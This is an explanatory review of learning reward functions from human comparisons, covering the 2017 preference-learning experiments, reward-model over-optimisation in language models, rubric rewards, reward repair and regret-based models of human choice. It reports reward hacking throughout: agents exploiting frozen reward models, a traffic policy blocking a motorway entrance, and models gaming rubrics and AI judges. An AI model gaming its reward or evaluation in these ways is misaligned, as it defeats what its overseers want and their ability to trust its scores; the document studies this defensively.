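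| Game | 2017 team, 3,300 answers | 2017 team, 5,500 answers | Ibarz and colleagues, 3,400 answers | Ibarz and colleagues, 6,800 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Agents trained on 3,300 simulated answers matched or nearly matched ordinary training in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agents eventually got near that level but learned more slowly. They never reached it in Space Invaders or Breakout, though they improved a good deal. They often passed the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 in Breakout, or 50 "with enough labels". The table shows 20 for both 3,300 and 5,500 answers, so the score of 50 presumably took more than 5,500.

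In most games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer simulated ones. The team suggested that this might be because people make mistakes, because different contractors working on the same run disagree, or because contractors work at uneven rates, which may concentrate their answers in one narrow stage of the agent's training. Mistakes alone probably don't explain much of the gap. Ibarz and colleagues found that their own human judges answered wrongly 5 to 10 percent of the time, and when they added errors at that rate to simulated answers, performance hardly dropped in most games.

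Qbert was the clearest failure with human answers. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours, and the agent never learned to finish the first level. It did much better with simulated answers, so the algorithm could learn the game. The team thought short clips of Qbert might be confusing and hard to judge. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout, which is a harsher assessment of Breakout than the one in the paper.

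In Enduro, by contrast, the contractors' answers worked better than simulated ones. Points in this racing game depend on passing other cars, which an agent that steers at random rarely manages, so the actor-critic method learned little even from the real score. It did no better with simulated answers, as the zeros in the table show. The contractors, however, tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. This gave the agent something to learn from before it could pass one, and it ended up doing better than ordinary actor-critic training and about as well as deep Q-learning. Leike and colleagues called the result superhuman. The follow-up's high Enduro scores with simulated answers suggest that the obstacle had been the actor-critic agent's exploration and that comparisons themselves could convey the goal.

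People may not be generally good at encouraging useful first steps, despite the results in Ant and Enduro. The human judges in the follow-up, contractors with similar instructions, also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but their answers often trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. BeamRider was the only game in the follow-up where human answers beat simulated ones.

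Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) later compared human and simulated judges more carefully in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, and called earlier evaluations with people, including the 2017 one, cursory. They had 50 people judge every pair of clips, took the majority answer, and averaged the results over ten runs. The tasks were to make a simulated two-legged robot stand, walk and run. After the first round of questions, when the human and simulated judges had seen exactly the same clips, the human answers produced better agents. In walking, for example, these agents earned 87 percent of the reward that ordinary training earned, against 69 percent with simulated answers.

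By the end, the order had reversed. After the last round of questions, the agents trained on human answers earned 61 percent of the ordinary reward for standing, 80 percent for walking and 53 percent for running, while those trained on simulated answers earned 96, 91 and 60 percent. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that people can't guide an agent as precisely once its behaviour is close to the target. If this holds more widely, the 2017 finding that human answers are only slightly worse depends on how far training has gone, and experiments that use only simulated answers, as most in this field do, can make a method look better than it would be with people.

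### Behaviours without a score

The team also tried three tasks that have no reward function, using the same settings as before. Hopper learned from 900 answers to do backflips, landing upright each time. A reward function the team wrote by hand in two hours produced a less elegant flip. Half-Cheetah, the robot from the Cheetah task, learned to move forward on one leg in under an hour, from 800 answers.

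In Enduro, the agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, after about 1,300 answers and 4 million frames of play. It stayed almost exactly even with the moving cars for much of the time, although changes in the background confused it. This is perhaps the best evidence that the agent got its goal from the answers, because any clue to the normal goal that the team had overlooked would have pushed it to overtake.

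However, the authors themselves gave the answers for all three behaviours. They knew how the algorithm worked and had a clear idea of what they wanted, and they judged whether the agent had succeeded. They showed the results in videos and gave no success rates. The demonstrations show what experts could do with an hour of comparisons, but it is unclear how well a contractor would have done. The Enduro result has some outside support, because an open-source reproduction of the OpenAI and DeepMind paper also used human answers to train an agent to stay alongside other cars.

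### Which parts of the method mattered

The team then changed one part of the method at a time to see what each contributed. They used simulated answers throughout, generally 700 per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game.

Asking all the questions at the beginning led to poor performance. The reward model learned only part of the real reward from the early clips, and maximising that part could lead to bizarre behaviour, such as endless rallies in Pong.

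On the robot tasks, the team also tried comparing single frames instead of clips, and would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. They didn't try this on Atari, because the reward model there already takes four consecutive frames as input.

The experiments gave much weaker support for choosing the pairs on which the three reward models disagreed. This method sometimes did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than random choice in their games, and they went back to a single reward model because training several slowed the updates.

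The 2017 test with a single reward model is harder to interpret because it changed two things. With only one model, there was no disagreement between models to guide the choice of questions, so the program also had to choose them at random. Isolating the benefit of averaging three models requires comparing this test with the one that kept three models but chose questions at random. The team published learning curves for the single model, and for a version without the penalty on large weights, but didn't discuss either in the text. The last test, described earlier, replaced comparisons with exact scores.

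### What the answers cost

For an Atari game, the team estimated about $25 for computing and $36 for labour. The computing estimate covers one day on a rented machine that cost about $700 a month. For labour, they assumed that 5,000 answers take five hours, paid at the US minimum wage.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring little benefit, since the computing already cost about as much as the people. Its settings imply that people saw only a small fraction of the play. Each clip had 25 steps, so 5,500 pairs of clips contain 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the 50 million steps in a training run. At 15 steps per second, that is around 5 hours of footage out of more than 900 hours of play.

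The labour estimate is somewhat low, since five thousand answers in five hours means one every 3.6 seconds without a break. Ibarz and colleagues later assumed 750 answers per hour, which would raise the cost to about $48. Neither figure includes the researchers' time or any failed runs, and the estimate was dropped from the published version. Even so, a small research group could afford this unless the estimate is wrong by a large factor.

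Leike and colleagues wrote that the method would need fewer comparisons before it could work on real-world problems. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, Dario Amodei, one of the paper's authors, described the results as limited to very simple environments. He suggested that people might give more information per answer, for example by using language or pointing to the part of the screen that shows good behaviour.

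### What the design can show

The hidden reward functions made success measurable, but they also narrowed what the experiments could test. A contractor comparing clips of Hopper presumably doesn't care whether a one-legged robot moves to the right, and was following instructions to treat that as good. On the standard tasks, the team tested whether hundreds of comparisons could train an agent to score highly on a goal that somebody had already described in a sentence or two. Mostly they could. The experiments didn't test whether comparisons can capture what a person values, because the contractors' own values played little part in their choices.

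The tasks were also well suited to short clips. A robot's speed or a hit on an enemy ship is visible within two seconds, and the team had removed the one part of the robots' reward functions that people couldn't see. The Qbert results suggest that performance can drop quickly when clips are merely confusing. The experiments give little evidence about tasks whose results appear much later or out of view, or where failure can look like success, as happened with a grasping robot that OpenAI described.

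A high score doesn't show that the reward model is right, either, since an agent can do well with a reward model that is wrong about situations it never visits. A reviewer of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* asked how closely the learned reward matched the real one. Ibarz and colleagues later checked this directly by plotting one against the other. With human answers, the two agreed well in Enduro, but not in Breakout, Pong or the exploration game Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, this was partly because the human judge penalised dying, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

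Instructions can also omit part of what their author means. When Metcalf and colleagues reused the 2017 instructions for the walking robot, they got a robot that ran, with both feet off the ground at once. The instructions specified movement to the right and, as a tiebreaker, height, but didn't require one foot to stay on the floor.

The reviewers disagreed about how much was new. One called the method a trivial extension of earlier work and another called it rather incremental, while a third expected it to get a lot of attention. The two critics had a point, since most of the algorithm already existed. The team added evidence that it worked with neural networks, on tasks with dozens of moving parts or only images as input, and with inexpensive answers from ordinary people.

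The scores are now outdated because they depended heavily on the reinforcement learning methods of the time. Changing the method a year later raised the Enduro score from 0 to 1,600 and lowered the BeamRider score from 10,000 to 3,000. Developers who train language models today use comparisons especially for questions that have no correct answer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the examples of which poem is better and which tone is kinder. Of the 2017 experiments, only the three new behaviours involve questions like these, and the people who judged those clips had also invented the tasks.

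## What learning the reward does for the specification problem

The backflip is the clearest example of what a learned reward function saves. For comparison, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same one-legged robot, and OpenAI published it. At each step the robot earns

(backward spin) × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

Backward spin is how fast the body rotates backwards. Joint effort is the force in each joint times its speed, added up over all the joints. So the robot earns points for spinning backwards, and more if it is also high up, pushing with its joints or travelling backwards. It learned to flip, but its flip was "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from less than an hour of comparisons.

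The formula doesn't reward a clean landing or a smooth jump. Few people could have written it, since that meant knowing which of the robot's readings measured rotation and settling on the numbers 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Nearly anyone could answer a comparison, because they only had to see which clip looked more like a backflip. This is a single example, judged by the people who invented the method, and a third hour of work might have produced a better formula.

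### What people no longer have to do

A person who trains a reward model has to be able to tell which of two pieces of behaviour is closer to what they want. They don't have to define the goal, as they would if they wrote the reward function by hand, or carry out the task, as they would if they gave demonstrations. They also don't have to know which actions lead to a good result. Leike and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning algorithm handles this problem, known as credit assignment.

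People can also correct the goal during training. With a written reward function, the plate robot's designer would discover after training that the robot carries one plate back and forth, then edit the function and start again. With comparisons, a person who sees a clip of the robot taking a plate out of the sink marks it as worse, which changes the reward while the robot is still learning.

Leike and colleagues hoped that learning the reward function would eventually solve every problem of specifying what an agent should do. They argued that a suitable reward function must exist whenever acceptable behaviour does. Such a function could reward the agent every few steps only if its behaviour so far belongs to the set of behaviours the user would accept. An agent that maximises this reward will behave acceptably. The argument is sound, but it gives no reason to think that a neural network could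 learn such a function from a practical number of answers. Leike and colleagues list as an assumption that user intentions can be learned accurately enough.

Being able to recognise good behaviour also doesn't help if the agent never produces any. In the exploration games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, Ibarz and colleagues found that agents made no progress from comparisons alone, so they had to start the agents off with recordings of an expert player. Even one recorded game was typically enough to improve performance significantly, averaged over the games. When an agent is unlikely to find good behaviour by chance, comparisons therefore work better alongside demonstrations than in place of them.

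Corrections also come after the fact, because a person can mark down a bad clip only once the agent has done the bad thing. This is harmless in a simulator but can be dangerous in the real world. Leike and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that might use poisonous ingredients, where a person could mark down the mistake only after the robot had made it.

### Where the reward model has seen too little

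A reward model is still a stand-in for what the person wants, so learning the reward function instead of writing it doesn't remove the specification problem. It replaces mistakes in the written function with mistakes in the learned one. Some of these mistakes come from wrong answers, which a later section discusses, but a reward model can be wrong even if every answer is right.

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to the clips that people judged, and training pushes the agent away from those clips. Suppose that in all the early clips of a robot, a plate near the sink was a sign of progress. The reward model may then give a high score to holding a plate just above the sink. This does no harm while the robot can barely lift a plate, but once it can lift one easily, it may hold a plate there forever. Training reinforces any behaviour that the model scores too high by mistake,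 so the agent tends to learn that behaviour.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) reports that when the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. A paddle that moves at random misses often and rarely wins a point, so the early clips presumably contained plenty of evidence that missing is bad and very little that scoring is good. Mistaken judgments didn't cause the problem, because a program compared the clips using the real score.

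Fresh comparisons help because they are based on the agent's current behaviour. Once the agent can return the ball, some clips show it winning a point and others show it only keeping the rally going. Each answer that favours the winning clip records a preference for winning points over prolonging the rally, which the early answers left out.

Ibarz and colleagues tested the same weakness with reward models that had already worked well. They took the reward model from the best run in each of nine Atari games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This should have been easier than the original training, since the reward model was complete from the start. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward rose dramatically while its real score collapsed.

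A reward model that has trained one agent successfully isn't necessarily safe to use with another. The first agent either never found the loopholes or found them while people were still comparing its clips. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models, and concluded that continued comparisons are effective at preventing it in Atari games. Even with continued comparisons, the real score sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when people's comparisons contained errors. People can also mark down a loophole only if it appears in the clips they see, which show a tiny part of what the agent does. Leike and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, called this problem possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

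### From games to language models

OpenAI researchers soon moved the method from games to text. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used comparisons to train the language model GPT-2 to continue texts in a given style and to summarise articles. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred the models' summaries to those the posts' authors had written. InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues presented in 2022, extended the method to requests of all kinds. The language model is now the policy, and people compare whole replies instead of clips.

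These systems usually add a penalty for drifting away from the language model that training started with. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the usual formula. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common name for the procedure.) With *λ* for the strength of the penalty, a reply *y* to a request *x* earns

*r̂*(*x*, *y*) − *λ* log( *π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*) )

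Here *π*₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the original model would give this reply, and *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability under the model in training. If training has made a reply ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3*λ*. The average of the logarithm over the model's replies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Staying close to the original model makes sense for a language model because the original already writes fluently, and the reward model is most reliable on replies like the original's, which are the kind people judged. An Atari agent starts out playing at random, so there is no point in keeping it near its starting policy.

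### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be trained to raise its score from a reward model before its replies get worse. Collecting enough human judgements to measure this would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. With it they generated 100,000 comparisons, always marking the reply it scored higher as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons and treated the large model's score, called the gold score, as the true quality of a reply.

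The team raised the small reward model's score either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* replies and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-*n* sampling also moves the distribution of replies away from the original, by a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 replies and 10 for 60,000.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score went on rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

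- best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The number *α* describes how much early optimisation helps, and *β* how quickly it starts to do harm. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Suppose, for illustration, that *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25. The gold score is highest at *d* = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 replies. At *d* = 4, the reply chosen from about 24 million is no better on average than one picked at random. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

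The best-of-*n* curve is well supported, because the team chose its form after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies and then tested it on up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both vary equally. Choosing high-scoring replies then selects for both quality and noise, so on average half of the apparent improvement is real. Under the usual assumptions about the noise, that would slow progress but never reverse it. The gold score can fall only if the reward model is wrong about unusual replies in a more systematic way. Gao and colleagues give an example they had seen in other experiments. If longer replies were always better in the training data, the reward model may give higher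 scores to longer replies, however long they are, and the language model will learn to write far too much.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score started to fall at about the same distance from its starting point. The penalty for drifting worked no better than stopping training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

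The gold model was a neural network of the same kind as the ones it was training, so it may have made some of the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues also left out any difference between the answers people give and what they want. They noted that their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might no longer hold once models could. Current models are much stronger, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes them as able to reason about how they are being evaluated. The fitted curves are therefore better evidence about how over-optimisation arises than about when it begins in current models.

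Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

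### More rounds, more answers, better answers

Gao and colleagues also predicted how much fresh comparisons should help. They assumed that a total distance *d* is split equally into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, and that every round follows the same curve. Each round then adds (*d*/*k*)(*α* − *β* log(*d*/*k*)), so the total exceeds that of a single round by *βd* log *k*. Going from one round to two raises the total by 0.69*βd*, while going from three to four raises it by only 0.29*βd*.

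Wolf and colleagues tried this over four rounds with a small language model, using a larger reward model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every version they tested. These results roughly match the prediction. However, their most reliable version restarted from the original language model each round, so the distances didn't accumulate as the prediction assumes. Models that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

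They got the best results by training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far. The 2017 team had discarded old answers in the Atari games. The tasks are too different to say that either team was wrong, but old answers can be useful, for instance as examples of bad behaviour for the reward model.

Some comparisons are more valuable than others. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a reward model's errors do the most damage when they concern the best replies. In the best balance between reward and drift, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by *e*^(*r*/*λ*), where *r* is its score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and *λ* is 0.1, training favours a reply that scores 1 over one that scores 0.5 by a factor of 148. The trained model therefore rarely gives mediocre replies, so mistakes about them hardly matter. In the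 paper's calculations, a reward model that ranked only the top tenth of replies correctly soon came close to the best possible result, while one that reversed the order at the top led to collapse.

This is a problem for learning from comparisons, because an untrained model rarely produces excellent replies. As in Pong, people give the fewest judgments about the behaviour that training is supposed to produce.

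Simply collecting more answers is a slow remedy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the improvement that *M* comparisons can support. These comparisons involve at most 2*M* different replies, and in their model the program knows nothing about any others. The most it can do is find the best of the replies it has seen. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the gain is at most

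*σ* √(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *K* is the permitted KL divergence and *p* is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given request. With *p* = 1 and no limit on drift, 600 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow up to 5.2. The formula also implies that the permitted drift should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less wastes information, and allowing more invites over-optimisation.

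Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over the same range, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score. But log *M* explained 99.0 percent, so in this case the fits are too close to favor either. Growth in proportion to *M* explained only 57 percent, which rules it out. The trend held when random errors changed a third of the answers. The researchers haven't yet tested it with human answers or by training a language model; they only selected or reweighted replies that a fixed model had already written.

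### Comparisons beside other rewards in 2026

Comparisons are now one of several sources of reward for language models. When a program can check the result, such as the answer to a sum or code that has to pass tests, developers can use the check as the reward. They are then writing the reward function by hand again, for tasks where that is easy. For other tasks, they still train reward models on comparisons, and in September 2026 Aouad and colleagues described learning a model of user preferences, explicitly or implicitly, as a typical part of training. AI systems also make many of the judgements that people used to make.

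One form of AI judgement is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a particular request. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the request is for a diagnosis, and the rubric might give a high weight to naming the right illness and to recognising an emergency, and a low weight to mentioning the usual treatment. A second AI system decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If the weights are 5, 5 and 1, a reply that leaves out only the treatment scores 10/11, or 0.91.

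Zhang and colleagues used comparisons in a new way, to refine written rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each request, then looked at pairs of very good replies and turned their differences into new criteria. On medical requests, a small model trained with the first rubrics beat a stronger version of the same model 21.7 percent of the time. With rubrics refined on several varied pairs, it won 34.4 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 also judged these contests, which made the experiment cleaner, but the results are weak evidence of whether people would agree. On a separate medical test with criteria written by experts, the score rose less, from 0.30 to 0.35.

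A rubric is easier to inspect than a neural network's score, but it is once again a written goal, and models exploit it as they do other written goals. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites studies from the same year in which models learned to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their replies fell, or took advantage of the AI judge's biases. One remedy is to leave out a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* instead proposes finding and repairing a rubric's faults before training starts.

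### Repairing a written reward

The same idea works for agents outside language. A written reward function is often nearly right, and throwing it away wastes what its author knew. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written function and use comparisons to learn a correction, which they add to it:

corrected reward = written reward + *g*

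The correction *g* is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, the program trains a policy on the corrected reward and collects human preferences between its runs and those of a reference policy, such as an older policy or one that imitates a few human examples. It then adjusts *g* to fit those preferences. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, as long as the contrast exposes what the trained policy is doing wrong.

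In the plate robot example, moving one plate back and forth earns 10 points under the written reward. Suppose the reference policy puts two plates in the sink and then stands still, earning 2. A person prefers the second run, so the written reward ranks the pair wrongly. The program could fix this by adding more than 8 points to the second run or taking more than 8 from the first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the training to favour taking points away, by penalising any correction to the preferred run. Both runs include putting plates in the sink, but only the first includes taking them out again, so the correction should fall mainly on that action. At −1 point for each plate taken out, moving a plate back and forth earns nothing, and clearing the table, which earns 3 points, becomes the best policy.

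The training also penalises corrections to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the written reward is wrong in some other way, such as by giving too few points to good behaviour.

They tested the method on four simulated tasks in which the written reward was known to fail. In the traffic task, the reward was the average speed of the vehicles, and the self-driving cars learned to block a motorway entrance so that no one else could join and slow the traffic. In the pandemic task, the written reward left out the political damage from lockdowns, so the policy kept strict rules in place even when infections were low. The other two tasks were setting insulin doses for diabetes and watering tomatoes in a small grid.

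After two corrections, the method clearly outperformed every alternative in three of the four tasks and matched learning a reward from scratch in the traffic task. By the end of the experiments, it matched or beat the alternatives in all four. One alternative, from concurrent work by Cao and colleagues (2025), also adds a learned correction but lacks the special penalties and the reference policy. The results are averages over only three runs. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so repair doesn't eliminate over-optimisation.

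The method still has to train a policy in every round, which is expensive or dangerous outside a simulator. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, avoid this by asking for preferences between hypothetical outcomes. Language models propose a few measurable features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of a lockdown. The program then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, and the answers determine how much weight each feature gets. The resulting reward functions came closer to the true reward function's ranking of behaviour than those a language model wrote directly, even when the model had a very detailed description of the goal.

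That ranking test used 500 runs by agents that had trained on the true reward. It therefore gives little information about loopholes, which appear when an agent trains on the learned reward, as happened with the frozen Atari models.

People didn't answer the comparisons in either project. In the repair experiments, a program judged whole runs by the true reward, and a run in the insulin task has 5,760 steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whole runs instead of short clips partly because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, and they may not.

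## How people compare two clips, and what the algorithm assumes

The 2017 algorithm assumes that people tend to pick the clip with the larger sum of rewards. If they judge clips in some other way, the algorithm will infer the wrong rewards from their answers. Unlike an error caused by too few clips, this one won't go away with more data.

### Judging results or judging decisions

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the left clip, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the right clip, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The left clip's rewards add up to 0 because nothing bad has happened yet, while the scrape makes the right clip's sum negative. An algorithm that assumes people compare clips by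 summed reward therefore predicts that they will prefer the left clip, though most people would presumably prefer the right one.

Knox and his co-authors propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. Their measure is the regret of the clip, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Write *V*(*s*) for the value of a situation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it always acts as well as possible. When every action has a predictable result,

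regret(*σ*) = *V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + *V*(end))

This compares what the agent could have had at the start of the clip with what it collected plus what it can still get.

Suppose the car loses 1 point for a scrape and 100 for a crash. In the left clip, the car starts in a safe situation with a value of 0, collects 0 points, and ends in a situation with a value of −100, so the regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. In the right clip, a scrape is the best possible outcome from the start, so the starting value is −1. The car collects −1 and ends safe, with a value of 0. The regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0, because the driver made no mistake.

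Both choice models use the Bradley-Terry formula, 1 / (1 + exp(−lead)), and differ only in how they measure the first clip's lead. With *R*₁ and *R*₂ for the summed rewards, the lead is

- summed reward: *R*₁ − *R*₂
- regret: regret(*σ*²) − regret(*σ*¹)

In the example, the left clip has a 73 percent chance of being chosen under the summed-reward model and almost no chance under the regret model.

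Luck complicates this. A winning lottery ticket makes for a clip with a large sum of rewards, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. To judge the decision and not the luck, the general formula compares, at each step, the value of the situation with the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* there and acting as well as possible afterwards:

regret(*σ*) = Σ ( *V*(*s*ₜ) − *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) )

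Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge clips by the decisions made or by how things turned out, and that training and screen design influence which they do.

The two models agree in the special case where nothing is random and both clips start in the same situation and run until the task is over. The difference in regret then equals the difference in summed reward. This is a reason to compare whole runs from a common starting point, although people then have much more to watch.

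The regret model also weakens an advantage of comparisons, which is that a person can judge a backflip without knowing how to do one. A person who judges by regret has to recognise which actions were the best available, and this gets harder the less they know about the task. Learning from demonstrations relies on a similar assumption, that the demonstrator is good at the task.

### What endless answers can't settle

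Knox and colleagues proved that a program sometimes can't work out how the agent should behave, even if people really do choose by summed reward and the program collects endless answers about every possible pair of clips.

An algorithm that assumes people compare clips by their summed reward cannot determine the overall level of the reward from clips of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted answers, but it can change the best policy. For example, in a maze that ends when the agent reaches the exit, a reward of −1 per step makes it best to leave as quickly as possible. Adding 2 points per step raises the reward to +1, which makes it best never to leave.

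The constant is harmless if every run has the same length, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's total. The 2017 team removed endings from its tasks so that the endings wouldn't give away the goal, and this also hid the problem. Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers may give all tasks a fixed length partly because they get poor results otherwise. Some researchers, including the 2017 team, set the level of the reward by normalising it, but they don't discuss what this assumes about the goal.

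Comparisons can also fail to show whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose an agent can play safe and get 0 points, or take a risk that loses 10 points half the time and wins 11 the other half. The risk is worth 0.5 points on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize were 9 points, the risk would be worth −0.5, and the agent should play safe. A person who compared clips of the three outcomes by summed reward and never made mistakes would prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the prize was 11 or 9. These answers rank the outcomes but don't show how much better one is than another, which the agent needs to know to decide whether to take the risk.

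In the Bradley-Terry model, the rate of wrong answers depends on the gap in reward, so with enough answers, people's mistakes would reveal the size of the prize. With these numbers, a person would wrongly prefer playing safe to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and once in 8,000 if it were 9. Nobody could measure such low rates in practice, and people choose the wrong clip by accident much more often than that. Knox and colleagues call it undesirable for an algorithm to depend on errors that follow one exact pattern.

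Answers based on regret don't have these problems. Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of such answers always determines which policies are best, whether or not people make mistakes. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is a best action, and positive regret otherwise. The clips that people never rate below any other therefore show which actions are best in each situation, and a policy is best if it uses only those actions. In the gamble with a prize of 11, a person who judges by regret prefers a clip of the agent taking the risk to one of it playing safe, even if the agent loses. With a prize of 9, they prefer the clip of it playing safe, even if the risky clip shows a win.

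The theorem establishes what a program could learn if people judged by regret and the program were built on that assumption. It doesn't establish that people do judge this way. When it isn't known how a person's reward function leads to their behaviour, much more remains undetermined, as a later section explains.

### An experiment with a delivery van

To find out how people actually choose, Knox and colleagues had them compare clips of a van on a grid of 100 squares. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the run. It lost 1 point for each move, or 2 on brick roads. It also gained 1 point on squares with a coin and lost 1 on squares with a roadblock.

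The researchers first taught participants these rules, with points presented as dollars, and let them drive the van themselves. They had to teach the rules because they could calculate each clip's summed reward and regret only if they knew which reward function people had in mind. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, judging them by somebody else's goal, as in the 2017 experiments.

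Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who failed a quiz about the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 comparisons. The table shows how well each model predicted their choices. The loss is the one used to train reward models, and the last column converts it into the probability the model typically gave to the person's answer.

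| Choice model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The regret model predicted people's answers better, but neither model predicted them well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs of clips on which the two models disagree, so the difference might be smaller on randomly chosen pairs.

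They also fitted a model with separate weights for the value at the start of the clip, the rewards during it and the value at the end. Summed reward corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret to −1, 1 and 1. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.55. People apparently cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way, but subtracted only about half the value of where it had started. These weights are closer to the regret model's than to the summed-reward model's, though they don't match exactly.

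Allowing for a constant share of random answers, as the 2017 team had done, didn't improve any model's predictions. This is surprising, though the researchers had already excluded the people most likely to answer carelessly.

To test whether better predictions lead to better behaviour, Knox and colleagues learned reward functions from people's answers under each model and worked out the best policy for each reward function. Both models always produced near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 20 to 90.

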